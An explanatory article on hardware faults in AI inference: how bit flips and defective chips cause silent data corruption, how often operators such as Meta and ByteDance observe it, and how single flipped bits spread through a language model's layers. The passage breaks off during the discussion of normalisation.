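# Hardware faults and noise in deployed AI models: how inference errors arise, are mitigated and are measured

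## What is a hardware error, and how do reliability engineers describe it?

A hardware error is a wrong value in a computer caused by the physical machine rather than by a mistake in the software. The chips that run AI models sometimes store or compute a number wrongly. For example, radiation can flip a stored bit, or a worn circuit can multiply two numbers incorrectly. Many of these errors disappear before they affect the model's answer. Others crash the program, and some change the answer while the system appears to run normally. Engineers who built servers and spacecraft described and counted such errors long before neural networks were widely used, and AI researchers have adopted most of their vocabulary.

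### How a trained model runs

Inference means running a trained model on new inputs. Training has already fixed the model's weights, the stored numbers that it reuses for every input. The numbers that it computes afresh from the current input are its activations. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by its weights and adds up the products, so that output number i is

y_i = w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_in·x_n,

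where each x is an activation and each w a weight. For all outputs at once this is a matrix multiplication, y = Wx. A simple further function usually follows, and the results become the next layer's input. Layers do other things too, but large matrix multiplications dominate the work of a language model, as Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, point out. The quantities are large even in small models. Llama3.2-1B, one of the models that Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, put through their tests, has 16 layers and represents each piece of text by 2,048 numbers. One square weight matrix of that width holds about 4.2 million weights, and a single piece of text needs as many multiplications to pass through it.

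Those pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. In each layer, the model multiplies the activations by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values, which the attention mechanism uses to relate tokens to one another (*FlowPrefill*, 2026). The model stores the keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Prefill ends with the first new token. The model then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, a stage called decoding. At each step, it adds the newest token's keys and values to the cache and uses the whole cache to compute the next token, until it reaches a stopping condition. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for running very large models on a personal computer, describes prefill as limited by arithmetic, because it multiplies matrices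 by matrices, and decoding as limited by memory, because it multiplies matrices by single vectors and spends most of its time fetching stored numbers.

Huang and colleagues separate the prefill stage, which in their scheme only builds the cache, from a first-token stage, which processes the last prompt token to produce the first token of the answer. They do this because an error during prefill mainly damages the stored context, while an error during the first-token stage directly alters a token that the rest of the answer depends on.

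How long a wrong value lasts depends on where it is stored. A flipped bit in a weight stays wrong for every user and every prompt until the system loads a fresh copy. A wrong activation would normally be gone after one pass through the network, but a language model caches some activations and reuses them in later passes. It also feeds its own output back in as input, so one wrong token can change all the text after it.

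### From fault to error to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the definitions that most of the field uses. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and it becomes active when it produces an error.

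Suppose that one output wire of a multiplier is stuck at 1. This fault has no effect when the correct product has a 1 in that position. When the correct product has a 0 there, the circuit returns a wrong number, which is the error. The wrong number enters a sum, which becomes an activation and passes to the next layer. If the model still picks the same tokens, no failure has occurred, but if it gives a patient's dose as 50 milligrams instead of the 5 it would have given without the fault, the service has failed. The same chain from fault to error to failure repeats at every scale. A multiplier's failure is a fault in the chip, and the chip's failure is a fault in the service that runs on it.

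Later papers draw the line between fault and error at different levels of the system. *ITHICA* (2026), on defective processors, counts a wrong bit in a flip-flop (a circuit that holds a single bit) as a hardware error. *PHOENIX* (2026), on recovery during training, uses the term only for effects visible to software. A count of wrong flip-flops will be higher than a count of software-visible errors, since some wrong bits never affect anything software can detect.

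Faults also differ in how long they last, as Tahoori (2019) illustrates in *Reliable Computing I*. A permanent fault is always present, like a broken connection. An intermittent fault comes and goes with the condition or load of the hardware, like a loose connection. A transient fault comes from a passing condition in the environment and does not damage the hardware; the wrong value that remains is a soft error. Sources use these terms differently. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" for both transient physical faults and design faults that are hard to reproduce, while Meta (2025) classes crashes in its own data centres that depend on load or temperature as "transient errors".

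*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of an intermittent fault at ByteDance. It arose in training, but the same kind of chip runs finished models. Engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same cluster. In at least six of them, the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, suddenly jumped, and the later jumps came at quite different steps from the earlier ones. Two runs in between had no problems. An ordinary bug would tend to appear at the same point each time. The engineers suspected the floating-point circuits and took the machines offline to confirm that one held a defective GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models.

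Whether repeating a calculation reveals an error depends on how long the fault lasts. A passing disturbance is unlikely to affect the same operation twice, so the two results will disagree, but a permanent fault can produce the same wrong number both times.

The physical causes are these:

- **Particle strikes.** A neutron from a cosmic-ray shower, or an alpha particle from traces of radioactive material in the packaging, can release enough charge in the silicon to flip a bit.
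- **Manufacturing defects.** Some chips leave the factory with flaws that the final tests miss.
- **Ageing.** Long electrical stress changes a circuit's properties, and Zheng and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis that points to drifting resistance in the arithmetic circuits.
- **Low voltage.** A lower supply voltage saves power but slows the transistors and leaves less charge between a 0 and a 1.
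- **Heat.** Temperature alters the speed of a circuit, and a signal with little time to spare may then miss its clock tick.

Particle strikes cause transient faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in training, traces intermittent and permanent faults mainly to latent defects, ageing and overly aggressive voltage and frequency settings. These causes combine. For example, a slightly defective chip may compute correctly for months and make errors only when it is hot, under heavy load and receiving too little voltage.

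### Three outcomes

A flow chart in a lecture by Emer (2005) at MIT shows what can happen after a particle strikes a stored bit. If the program never reads the bit, the strike has no effect. If it does, the outcome depends on how the bit is protected. An error-correcting code repairs the bit. A code that can only detect errors reports the fault, and the program usually has to stop. Without protection, the program uses the wrong value, which may or may not change the result.

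Engineers sort the outcomes of an error into three main classes. In masking, the error disappears before it changes the output, for instance because the program multiplies the wrong value by zero. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result with no crash or warning. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is one that the system detects but cannot correct, and it usually ends in a crash or a restart. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts definitions from the Open Compute Project, an industry body that lists errors the hardware has repaired as a separate class. Other studies put crashes or frozen programs in their own class, so two reported shares of DUEs may not cover the same events.

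Emer's chart has another branch for what he calls a false DUE, in which a detector raises an alarm over a bit that would never have affected the result. Detection without correction therefore turns some harmless errors into crashes, as well as some silent corruptions.

It is hard to define a wrong result for a language model. Chai and colleagues count an SDC whenever any token differs from the output of a run without faults. This rule is strict and easy to apply, but it includes changes that few users would call failures, such as "twelve" in place of "12", so the SDC rate doesn't measure how often the model gives bad answers.

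Dimitris Gizopoulos, writing in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer architects, objects to another loose phrase, "SDC detection", because an error is no longer silent once a check has caught it. A check can lower the rate of SDCs by correcting the result or marking it as wrong.

### Counting errors

Engineers usually measure rare hardware failures in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one expected failure per billion device-hours. A part that runs for one year on average before failing has a rate of about 114,000 FIT, by Emer's conversion. Engineers also quote the mean time between failures, which is the mean time to failure plus the mean time to repair. Because a silent error does not interrupt operation or trigger a repair, the mean time between silent errors is simply the average time from one error to the next.

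FIT rates are convenient because the rates of individual chips can be added together. For example, a hypothetical chip that makes silent errors at a rate of 100 FIT errs on average once in 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years. An operator with 10,000 such chips has a combined rate of 1,000,000 FIT. That is a million errors per billion hours, or one about every 1,000 hours (six weeks).

The calculation assumes that all chips have the same error rate, which is a much better assumption for cosmic rays than for defects. If ten bad chips among the 10,000 produced every error, the fleet would still average one error per 1,000 hours, but each bad chip would have a rate of 100,000 FIT and the other 9,990 a rate of zero. The operator would then gain more from finding those ten chips than from protecting all 10,000. Gizopoulos adds that companies tend to publish the share of chips with a defect,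 which does not give the number of wrong results per hour. That number also depends on how often programs use the defective circuit and whether the defect is active at the time.

Bit error rate is the fraction of stored or transmitted bits that are wrong. A model with a billion 16-bit weights holds 16 billion bits, so at a bit error rate of one in a billion, about 16 of them would be wrong. Bit error rate doesn't measure errors over time, so converting it to FIT requires knowing how often bits flip and how long they stay flipped. Experimenters adjust it to control the severity of simulated faults. For example, *ReaLM* (2025), which proposes error checks for language-model hardware, raises it to make the faults more severe. Such experiments show how well a model tolerates a given bit error rate, but not whether any real chip reaches that rate.

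### Why protected memory does not protect arithmetic

An error-correcting code, or ECC, stores extra bits that let the hardware find and repair some flipped bits. The usual code for server memory corrects any single flip in a word and detects any double flip, and it typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records the parity of a chosen group of bits, meaning whether the group contains an odd or an even number of ones. When the memory controller reads the word, it recalculates the parities and compares them with the stored ones. A single flip causes mismatches in exactly the groups that contain the flipped bit. No two bits belong to the same set of groups, so the controller can locate the flipped bit from the pattern of mismatches and flip it back. Seven check bits are enough for this. The eighth covers the whole word and lets the controller distinguish one flip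 from two. After two flips, the controller can tell that the word is bad but not which bits to repair, so the error is a DUE. Three or more flips in one word can go undetected or cause a wrong repair.

All this protects a number only between when it is written and when it is read. Suppose that a multiplier reads 3 and 5 correctly but returns 13 instead of 15. The memory controller computes new check bits for 13 and stores a valid word, so later reads confirm only that the 13 has not changed. The multiplier could not carry the old check bits through the calculation either, because the parities of two factors do not determine the parities of their product.

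Field evidence and simulation both show that silent errors can occur even when ECC protects the memory. Zheng and colleagues examined machines with ECC-protected memory and attributed the silent errors to the logic. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU with ECC on its caches and memory, injected permanent faults into its circuits, and recorded about 25,000 cases of silent corruption.

### Putting errors in on purpose

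Natural errors are too rare and too hard to notice for most experiments, so researchers rely on fault injection. They put errors into a running or simulated system and compare its output with that of an error-free run. Huang and colleagues alter one value per trial. They imitate a fault in an arithmetic circuit by flipping bits in an activation just after the model computes it, and a fault in memory by flipping bits in a weight just before the model uses it. They also make the model choose the most probable token at every step, since random sampling would change the text even without a fault.

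Chai and colleagues compare three levels at which an experimenter can inject errors. Flipping bits in weights and activations is fast but ignores much of what happens inside a GPU. Simulating the processor's internal registers and components is far more faithful, but it can be orders of magnitude slower than real hardware and usually covers only older designs. Chai and colleagues work at a level between these two, flipping bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions use. Tung and colleagues inject errors at a still lower level, in single logic gates. Their campaign took more than three million simulator-hours and covered 63 short test programs, none of which was a whole language model.

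Every such experiment relies on a fault model, an assumption about which errors occur, where and how many. *ReaLM* injects errors only into computation, on the grounds that ECC handles memory errors. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) instead flips several bits at once in stored weights, to represent faults in an accelerator's on-chip memory. Either choice can be right, depending on which parts of the machine are protected. Deliberate bit flips are a separate problem, because an attacker chooses where they occur.

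Some experimental chips multiply with analog circuits instead of digital arithmetic. In analog in-memory computing, a grid of memory cells stores a layer's weights, each as the electrical conductance of one cell. The chip applies the activations as voltages along the rows, and each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage. The currents in each column add up on a shared wire to give the weighted sum the layer needs, so the weights never have to leave the memory. The result is less precise than a digital one. Because a conductance can take any value in a range, the typical error is a small deviation in nearly every weight, whereas a digital chip would have a few badly wrong bits among billions of correct ones. Cells that should be identical differ from one another (device variation), and their conductance keeps changing after programming (conductance drift).

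## How often do AI chips in service compute wrong results?

Chips that pass their factory tests can still compute wrong results without stopping, although most software had for decades assumed otherwise. Google and Meta, which both run very large fleets of servers, published evidence of this in 2021. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google's engineers described processor cores, the independent processors that share one chip, that had passed manufacturing tests but returned wrong results, often with no other symptom. They called these cores "mercurial". Such cores are extremely rare, but Google has enough servers to see the disruption they cause. Meta reported that it had tested hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in its servers, that made silent errors.

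*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at Meta in which a CPU calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24. Rows then went missing from a database, and the application lost data. The paper estimates that about one in a thousand devices has silent faults, whereas earlier research on cosmic rays had used a figure of one in a million.

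Meta gave the same figure of one in a thousand in July 2025 and linked it to the denser silicon of AI accelerators. However, Meta had already published that figure when its evidence came from CPUs, and it did not say in the 2025 account how many accelerators it had tested. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the rate in AI chips, though it is good evidence that silent faults are far more common than cosmic rays alone would explain.

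### How operators look for faulty chips

A chip with a silent fault writes nothing to the error logs, so the operator has to test for it. Meta's Fleetscanner tests servers when they leave service for a firmware upgrade or a repair. It runs calculations with known answers and sends any machine that gets one wrong to a quarantine pool. A second tool, Ripple, runs very short tests alongside live programs. Totals from Dixit and colleagues imply that a Fleetscanner test took about a minute on average and a Ripple test about 40 milliseconds. But Ripple ran 2.5 billion tests a month, compared with 68 million over Fleetscanner's lifetime.

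The two tools find partly different faults. In one family of CPU defects, Fleetscanner caught 93% of all the faults that either tool detected, and Ripple caught 77%. Both tools could find 70% of the faults, which took Ripple about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. By 2025, Meta was covering its whole fleet with Fleetscanner every 45 to 60 days. The 7% that only Ripple found appeared when a core switched frequently between test instructions and ordinary work, which a long test on an idle machine does not reproduce. These percentages overstate the true coverage because the total excludes faults that neither tool detected.

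Meta's third tool, Hardware Sentinel, analyses the exceptions that ordinary programs raise, such as crashes, instead of running tests. It flags a machine when these exceptions cluster on one core. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%.

Google's *SiliFuzz* (2021) generates test programs by trying many instruction sequences on software simulators of a CPU and keeping a varied, representative set. It then runs the set on many machines and compares their cores with one another. This can expose logic bugs, which are part of the design and so affect every chip of that version, and electrical defects, which occur on one or a few chips, often on a single core.

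### Silent errors in GPU training clusters

The most detailed evidence on GPUs comes from two studies presented in July 2026. Both describe training clusters at ByteDance, so they may cover some of the same chips.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible training failure, such as a loss that was no longer a number. The researchers found the incidents with Aegis, a detector they built into their company's training software. Training software often calculates the same intermediate values twice to save memory, and Aegis compares short fingerprints of the two results, which should match bit for bit. It also applies checksums to a sample of the large matrix operations and recalculates suspicious results.

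Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 510 FIT. Thirteen occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, after engineers had started removing the faulty GPUs. If both halves had equal GPU-hours, the rate fell from about 740 FIT to about 290. The average therefore depends on how thoroughly the operator has already removed faulty GPUs. A single incident can include one wrong number or many, so the incident rate doesn't measure how many wrong numbers the GPUs produced.

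Meta's experience with the Llama 3 models gives a similar figure. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, where silent corruption on GPUs caused roughly 1.4% of the failures. That is one silent corruption incident per 3.2 million GPU-hours, or about 315 FIT. They also cite Google's report of a silent corruption event every one to two weeks in its clusters of TPUs, the company's own AI chips, but this can't be converted to a rate per chip without the number of chips. For ByteDance, they cite 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months, but *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) uses "implicit failures" for jobs that hang or slow down as well as for silent corruption.

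All these rates are minimums because they exclude undetected errors. Lei and colleagues searched for such errors by repeating whole training tasks and investigating unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that Aegis did not check.

The share of faulty GPUs is harder to establish, because Lei and colleagues report GPU-hours rather than the number of GPUs. Their large tasks used about 10,000 GPUs. If one cluster of that size had run for all the reported GPU-hours, it would have taken just under five months, and the 13 faulty GPUs would be 1.3 per thousand, in line with Meta's estimate. The share would be lower if the hours were spread over more GPUs.

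Zheng and colleagues studied defective GPUs, which they define as those that repeat a calculation from a real training job and get a different result from healthy GPUs with the same input. Their diagnostic system, SDCHunter, starts after something suspicious happens in training. It divides the cluster into two copies, gives both the same data and looks for the group of machines whose results disagree. It then compares that group with a healthy one, layer by layer, to find the faulty GPU. The system has identified 40 defective GPUs, 23 of which the researchers examined in detail. They do not say what share of the fleet these GPUs represent.

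Only 25% of the defects appeared in tests before deployment. Another 25% emerged within the first two months of service, 10% within six months and 40% after around a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time. When the defective GPUs repeated the calculations that had revealed their defects, some gave a wrong result every time and others only once in 100 million repetitions.

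### Why standard tests miss faulty GPUs

Zheng and colleagues also checked how many of their known defective GPUs other methods could find:

| Method | When it runs | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, which repeats heavy matrix multiplications | Offline | 20% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | Offline | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | Offline | 37.5% |
| Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | During training | 17.5% |
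| Monitoring the loss and the size of the gradients | During training | 25% |
| Checking the optimiser's stored values against calculated limits | During training | 50% |

SDCHunter scored 100%, but this is weak evidence of how well it works, because the list contained only GPUs whose defects the team had already confirmed, mainly by replaying the original work. Hardware Sentinel's poor result contrasts with Meta's experience. Meta developed it for whole data centres and judged it by the exceptions that programs raise, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that by the time a GPU's logs showed anything abnormal, it was too late to detect the corruption.

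The same kind of test can detect different shares of faulty machines, depending on what tests the machines have already passed. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines with known silent errors and detected two. They cite a detection rate of about 70% from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Their eight machines had passed strict stress tests before entering the cluster, so the faults that such tests find easily had already been screened out.

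Many defects cause errors only with particular inputs. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a CPU that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but gives 10 for 3 times 4. One of the GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study made errors in 32-bit matrix multiplication only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Tests cannot cover every input, because two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations. At a billion per second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years for a single type of instruction.

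A test can miss a defect even when it uses inputs known to trigger it. Lei and colleagues repeated a matrix multiplication that had gone wrong on one GPU 920,000 times on the same chip. The GPU nearly always returned the correct value, about −8.58×10²⁰, but occasionally gave a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. If a defect appears on average once in 100 million repetitions, a test needs about 300 million repetitions to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

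Voltage, clock speed, temperature and age also affect whether a chip computes wrong results. Dixit and colleagues ran the same sequence of calculations on one device every day, and the device first failed after six months. A fault can also disappear temporarily. One GPU in the ByteDance cluster failed a diagnostic memory test, then passed every offline test after a reboot. The silent errors returned a month later, and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault again.

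Monitoring a defective GPU can miss the fault or even suppress it. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chip. Clock speeds, temperatures, status registers and ECC error counts looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. Both ByteDance teams therefore check the results of real work.

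### Memory errors that the hardware reports

Memory errors are much easier to count, because ECC detects most of them. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyses the logs of Delta, a University of Illinois computing system with 448 A100 and 608 H100 GPUs, two successive generations of NVIDIA data-centre chips. The logs cover 9.6 million GPU-hours on the A100s and 2.1 million on the H100s.

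An A100 ran for an average of 283,271 hours between uncorrectable memory errors, and an H100 for 88,768 hours. These are rates of about 3,500 and 11,300 failures per billion hours (FIT). Much of the difference arises because the H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s have 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was 24% shorter on the H100s. An operator with 1,000 H100s that had the same error rate as Delta's would see an uncorrectable memory error about every 89 hours.

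These averages rest on only 34 events for the A100s and 24 for the H100s, and they combine two kinds of event. NVIDIA's driver classifies double flips as uncorrectable, along with repeated single flips at the same address, because the repeated flips suggest a failing memory cell. Only one of the A100 events was a double flip, compared with 17 of the H100 events. On double flips alone, the H100s look much worse than the overall ratio of 3.2 suggests, but one A100 event is too few to say how much worse.

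Both chips can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one at the next reset. This replacement failed in 8 of the 24 H100 cases, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a shortage of spare rows. When it failed, the GPU could often stay in use by stopping the affected program and blocking off the faulty memory. Together, the recovery mechanisms limited the damage in 92% of the H100 cases. Still, after one double flip, the job on that GPU ended within 11 seconds and the machine was out of service for 19 hours.

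The logs leave out two other classes of memory error. Delta does not record isolated single-bit flips, so the study gives no rate for corrected errors. The logs also miss silent errors, which by definition go undetected by the hardware. These can still occur in memory protected by ECC. Lei and colleagues caught one at ByteDance, where a single bit of a stored number changed between the forward and backward passes of training and ECC raised no alarm.

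Uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s were about 20 times as frequent per GPU-hour as the silent incidents that Aegis found. The comparison is rough because the two clusters ran different workloads and the hardware reports only the memory errors.

### What particle beams measure

Soft errors are difficult to measure in an ordinary fleet because they are rare on any one chip and leave no damage. All the silent errors that Aegis detected were reproducible on the same GPUs, which suggests defective hardware rather than particle strikes. Aegis found no soft errors in 35 million GPU-hours, which at the 95% confidence level is compatible with any rate up to about 86 FIT. The limit is higher if one allows for the calculations that Aegis did not check.

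Engineers get around this by putting a running chip in a beam of neutrons or protons that is far more intense than natural radiation. They count the errors and divide by the fluence, the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre during the test. The result is the cross-section, an area that expresses how easily particles cause errors in the chip:

cross-section = errors ÷ fluence

Multiplying the cross-section by the natural flux, the number of particles that cross a square centimetre per hour, gives the expected error rate in service:

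error rate = cross-section × natural flux

Suppose a chip in a neutron beam makes 100 silent errors while 10 billion neutrons pass through each square centimetre. Its cross-section for silent errors is 10⁻⁸ square centimetres. At sea level in New York, the usual reference point, about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour. The expected rate there is therefore 1.3×10⁻⁷ errors per hour, or 130 FIT. The beam has delivered as many neutrons as the chip would receive in almost 90,000 years of normal use.

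A beam test's result applies to the program that ran during the test, and silent errors and crashes each need their own cross-section. The result also depends on the beam having a mix of particle energies similar to that of natural radiation. The error rate in service varies with altitude, because the particle flux is several times higher on a mountain than at sea level. Beam tests and fault injection can give different error rates for the same chip, partly because particles also hit circuits that an injection tool cannot reach. A beam test of a healthy chip does not measure errors from manufacturing defects or ageing, which are the main causes in the fleet studies.

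In 2025, Google tested Trillium, one of its recent TPUs, in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons for Project Suncatcher, a plan to run AI computers on satellites. The most sensitive part was the high-bandwidth memory, which began to behave irregularly after a total absorbed radiation dose of 2,000 rad. Google expected a shielded chip to receive about 750 rad in a five-year mission. No chip failed permanently from accumulated radiation at doses up to 15,000 rad, the highest tested. These results are encouraging for survival in orbit, but they concern gradual damage and do not provide a rate of wrong answers, least of all for a data centre on the ground, where the particle flux is much lower and neutrons cause most of the harm.

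### From training to inference

Direct evidence from inference hardware is scarce, and the clearest example concerns memory. Meta's MTIA 2i inference accelerator uses a type of memory with no built-in error correction (ECC). The memory controller could correct errors instead, but this would reduce throughput by 10–15%, so the engineers first measured how often errors occurred. Of an initial 1,700 servers, 24% had memory errors, typically on just one of a server's accelerator cards. The engineers decided this was too many and turned on error correction in the controller.

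Almost all the evidence on wrong arithmetic in AI chips comes from training. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, the summary of a conference talk, calls the effect of such errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood". The same defects probably affect inference too, because it runs on the same kinds of chip and uses many of the same operations. Of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, four first showed their defect in ordinary matrix multiplication, four in a layer that divides work among specialised subnetworks, and three in attention. Language models still need all of these operations once training is finished.

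The number format could make a large difference, however. Zheng and colleagues took four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication and tested them in several formats. All four gave correct results with the two common 16-bit formats, three made errors with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and two made errors with 8-bit integers. A model might therefore never trigger these defects when it runs in 16 bits, but trigger two of them when compressed to 8-bit integers. Four chips are too few to establish a general rule, and Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose matrix unit failed on 16-bit inputs.

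Defect rates also depend on workload. Zheng and colleagues expect the same age-related defects in other fleets that train at high utilisation. An inference fleet with quiet hours might age more slowly than a training fleet, but a busy one might not. The ByteDance rates are therefore a reasonable first estimate for inference on similar GPUs, though they were not measured on inference.

Training studies are a weaker guide to the damage errors do in inference than to how often they occur. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn because of silent errors. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a related study of real faulty hardware, found that the harm depended strongly on how stable the training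 was. Inference has no equivalent of training stability, because the weights no longer change. In training, GPUs share their results, so one wrong value can enter the whole model. During inference, a wrong calculation usually affects only the requests that the faulty chip handles. There may be many of these, and Meta warns that a persistent fault can affect thousands of users.

Errors are also harder to notice during inference. Engineers training a model can watch its loss, although this missed most of the known defective GPUs. During inference they have no loss curve to watch and usually no known correct answer to check against. Aegis made 12 of its 18 detections by comparing calculations that training often performs twice anyway, and inference repeats few calculations this way. An anomaly detector may still catch large deviations, but Meta says that smaller ones need extensive debugging.

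As a result, a faulty GPU could stay in service for a long time. If the ByteDance rate of 510 FIT applied to an inference fleet of 10,000 GPUs, a new incident would occur about every eight days. Under a schedule like Fleetscanner's, a GPU that became defective just after a scan would stay in service for another 45 to 60 days. If the test inputs never triggered the fault, repeating the same test would not find it, and the GPU would stay in service even longer.

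## What does one flipped bit do inside a neural network?

A flipped bit can change a number by less than one per cent or multiply it by more than 10³⁸, depending on which part of the number the bit encodes. The network then multiplies, adds and rescales the wrong number many times, and most errors disappear before they change the model's answer. Flips in memory addresses, however, often crash the program.

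### What each bit stands for

Most models use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent, and the rest hold the fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction)

The bias is a fixed offset that allows negative powers of two, and the fraction runs from 0 to just under 1. Float16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and a bias of 15. Bfloat16 is also 16 bits long but has 8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits and a bias of 127. Float32 has 23 fraction bits and the same exponent field as bfloat16.

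In bfloat16, 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7×10³⁸. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, use the same example to show how far a single flip can move a weight. In float16, the exponent field of 0.5 holds 14, or 01110. The flip gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, which is 32,768. Flips elsewhere in the number do much less:

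| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result in bfloat16 | Result in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7×10³⁸ | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7×10⁻²⁰ | 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 | 0.5005 |

The direction of the flip matters too. In all three formats, every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Flipping it to 1 usually multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸ in bfloat16 and float32, or by 65,536 in float16. If the number's size is at least 1 but below 2, the flip fills the exponent with ones, which the formats reserve for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. Numbers of size 2 or more already have a 1 there, so the flip shrinks them almost to zero, which is usually much less harmful. Most weights are close to zero, so about one in 16 random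 flips in a 16-bit weight makes it enormous.

Huang and colleagues flipped individual bits in the activations of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion weights, running in float16. The model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell to 62.8% when they flipped the top exponent bit, but stayed above 80% for every other bit position.

An 8-bit integer has no exponent. The format stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale to get the value. A scale of 1/128 gives values from −1 to just under 1. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the value by 128 steps, or 1, turning 0.5 into −0.5. This is the largest change a single flip in the stored integer can cause, which fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that integer versions of a model tolerated flipped weights better than the bfloat16 original. However, the scale is a weak point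 because it is usually a floating-point number shared by many weights, so a flip in its exponent would change all of them at once.

### How the error spreads through a matrix

When a model processes several tokens together, it stacks their activations in a matrix X with one row per token. A layer with weights W then computes Y = XW. The output number j for token t is

Y_tj = X_t1·W_1j + X_t2·W_2j + … + X_tn·W_nj

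If one weight, W_ij, is wrong by δ, the output Y_tj is wrong by X_ti·δ for every token t. Only output j is affected, so the error fills one column of Y. If one activation, X_ti, is wrong by δ instead, Y_tj is wrong by δ·W_ij for every output j. Only token t is affected, so the error fills one row.

A second multiplication widens the difference between weight errors and activation errors. A weight error puts one wrong number in every row of Y, and the next layer spreads it across the row, so the entire output matrix is wrong. An activation error affects only one row of Y, and that row is still the only wrong one after the next layer. Sun and colleagues traced both patterns in a real model by flipping the top bit of one weight and, separately, of one activation. The activation error stayed in its row until the next attention step, where tokens exchange information. From there it can reach later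 tokens, which read the damaged token's keys and values, but not earlier tokens.

The formula also shows that the harm from a wrong weight depends on the activation that multiplies it. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence against deliberate bit flips, also tests random flips in the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Catastrophic failures were rare, and those the researchers traced all came from flips in weights that multiply the same activation, number 706. That activation reached a size of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip therefore did at least 30 times as much damage there as in a weight multiplied by one of those neighbours.

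A weight error affects fewer outputs when a layer processes only one token. The input then has one row, so a wrong weight changes one output number, and the activation that multiplies it is often small. Huang and colleagues' results on the yes-or-no questions fit this explanation. Their three models averaged 83.7% accuracy without faults. During prefill, which processes many tokens together, weight faults lowered accuracy to 82.1% and activation faults to 82.8%. In the first-token stage, which processes a single token, weight faults lowered it only to 83.1%, while activation faults lowered it to 79.5%.

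### How a network hides an error or passes it on

Several parts of a network can remove an error, though most of them can also let it through or make it worse.

**Activation functions.** After a matrix multiplication, many networks apply a simple function to each number. ReLU, common in older networks, replaces every negative number with zero, so an error disappears if both the correct and the wrong values are negative. Many current language models use SiLU, which also brings large negative numbers close to zero but leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. A saturating function, whose output levels off, limits errors in both directions. For example, the softmax function in attention turns scores into shares that add up to 1. A huge wrong score cannot produce a share above 1, but it can take almost the entire total, so that attention draws information from the wrong place in the text.

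**Normalisation.** Before each main calculation, a language model rescales a token's activations to a standard size. A common method, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root mean square of the row and multiplies it by a learned factor g:

new x_i = g_i · x_i ÷ √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n)

Suppose a row has 2,048 numbers, all of size 1, and the learned factors are ignored. If an error changes one number to 10, the root mean square rises to only 1.02, and normalisation shrinks the other numbers by about 2%. If the error changes it to 32,768, the root mean square rises to 724. Normalisation then reduces the wrong number to 45, but it also shrinks each of the others to about 0.001.

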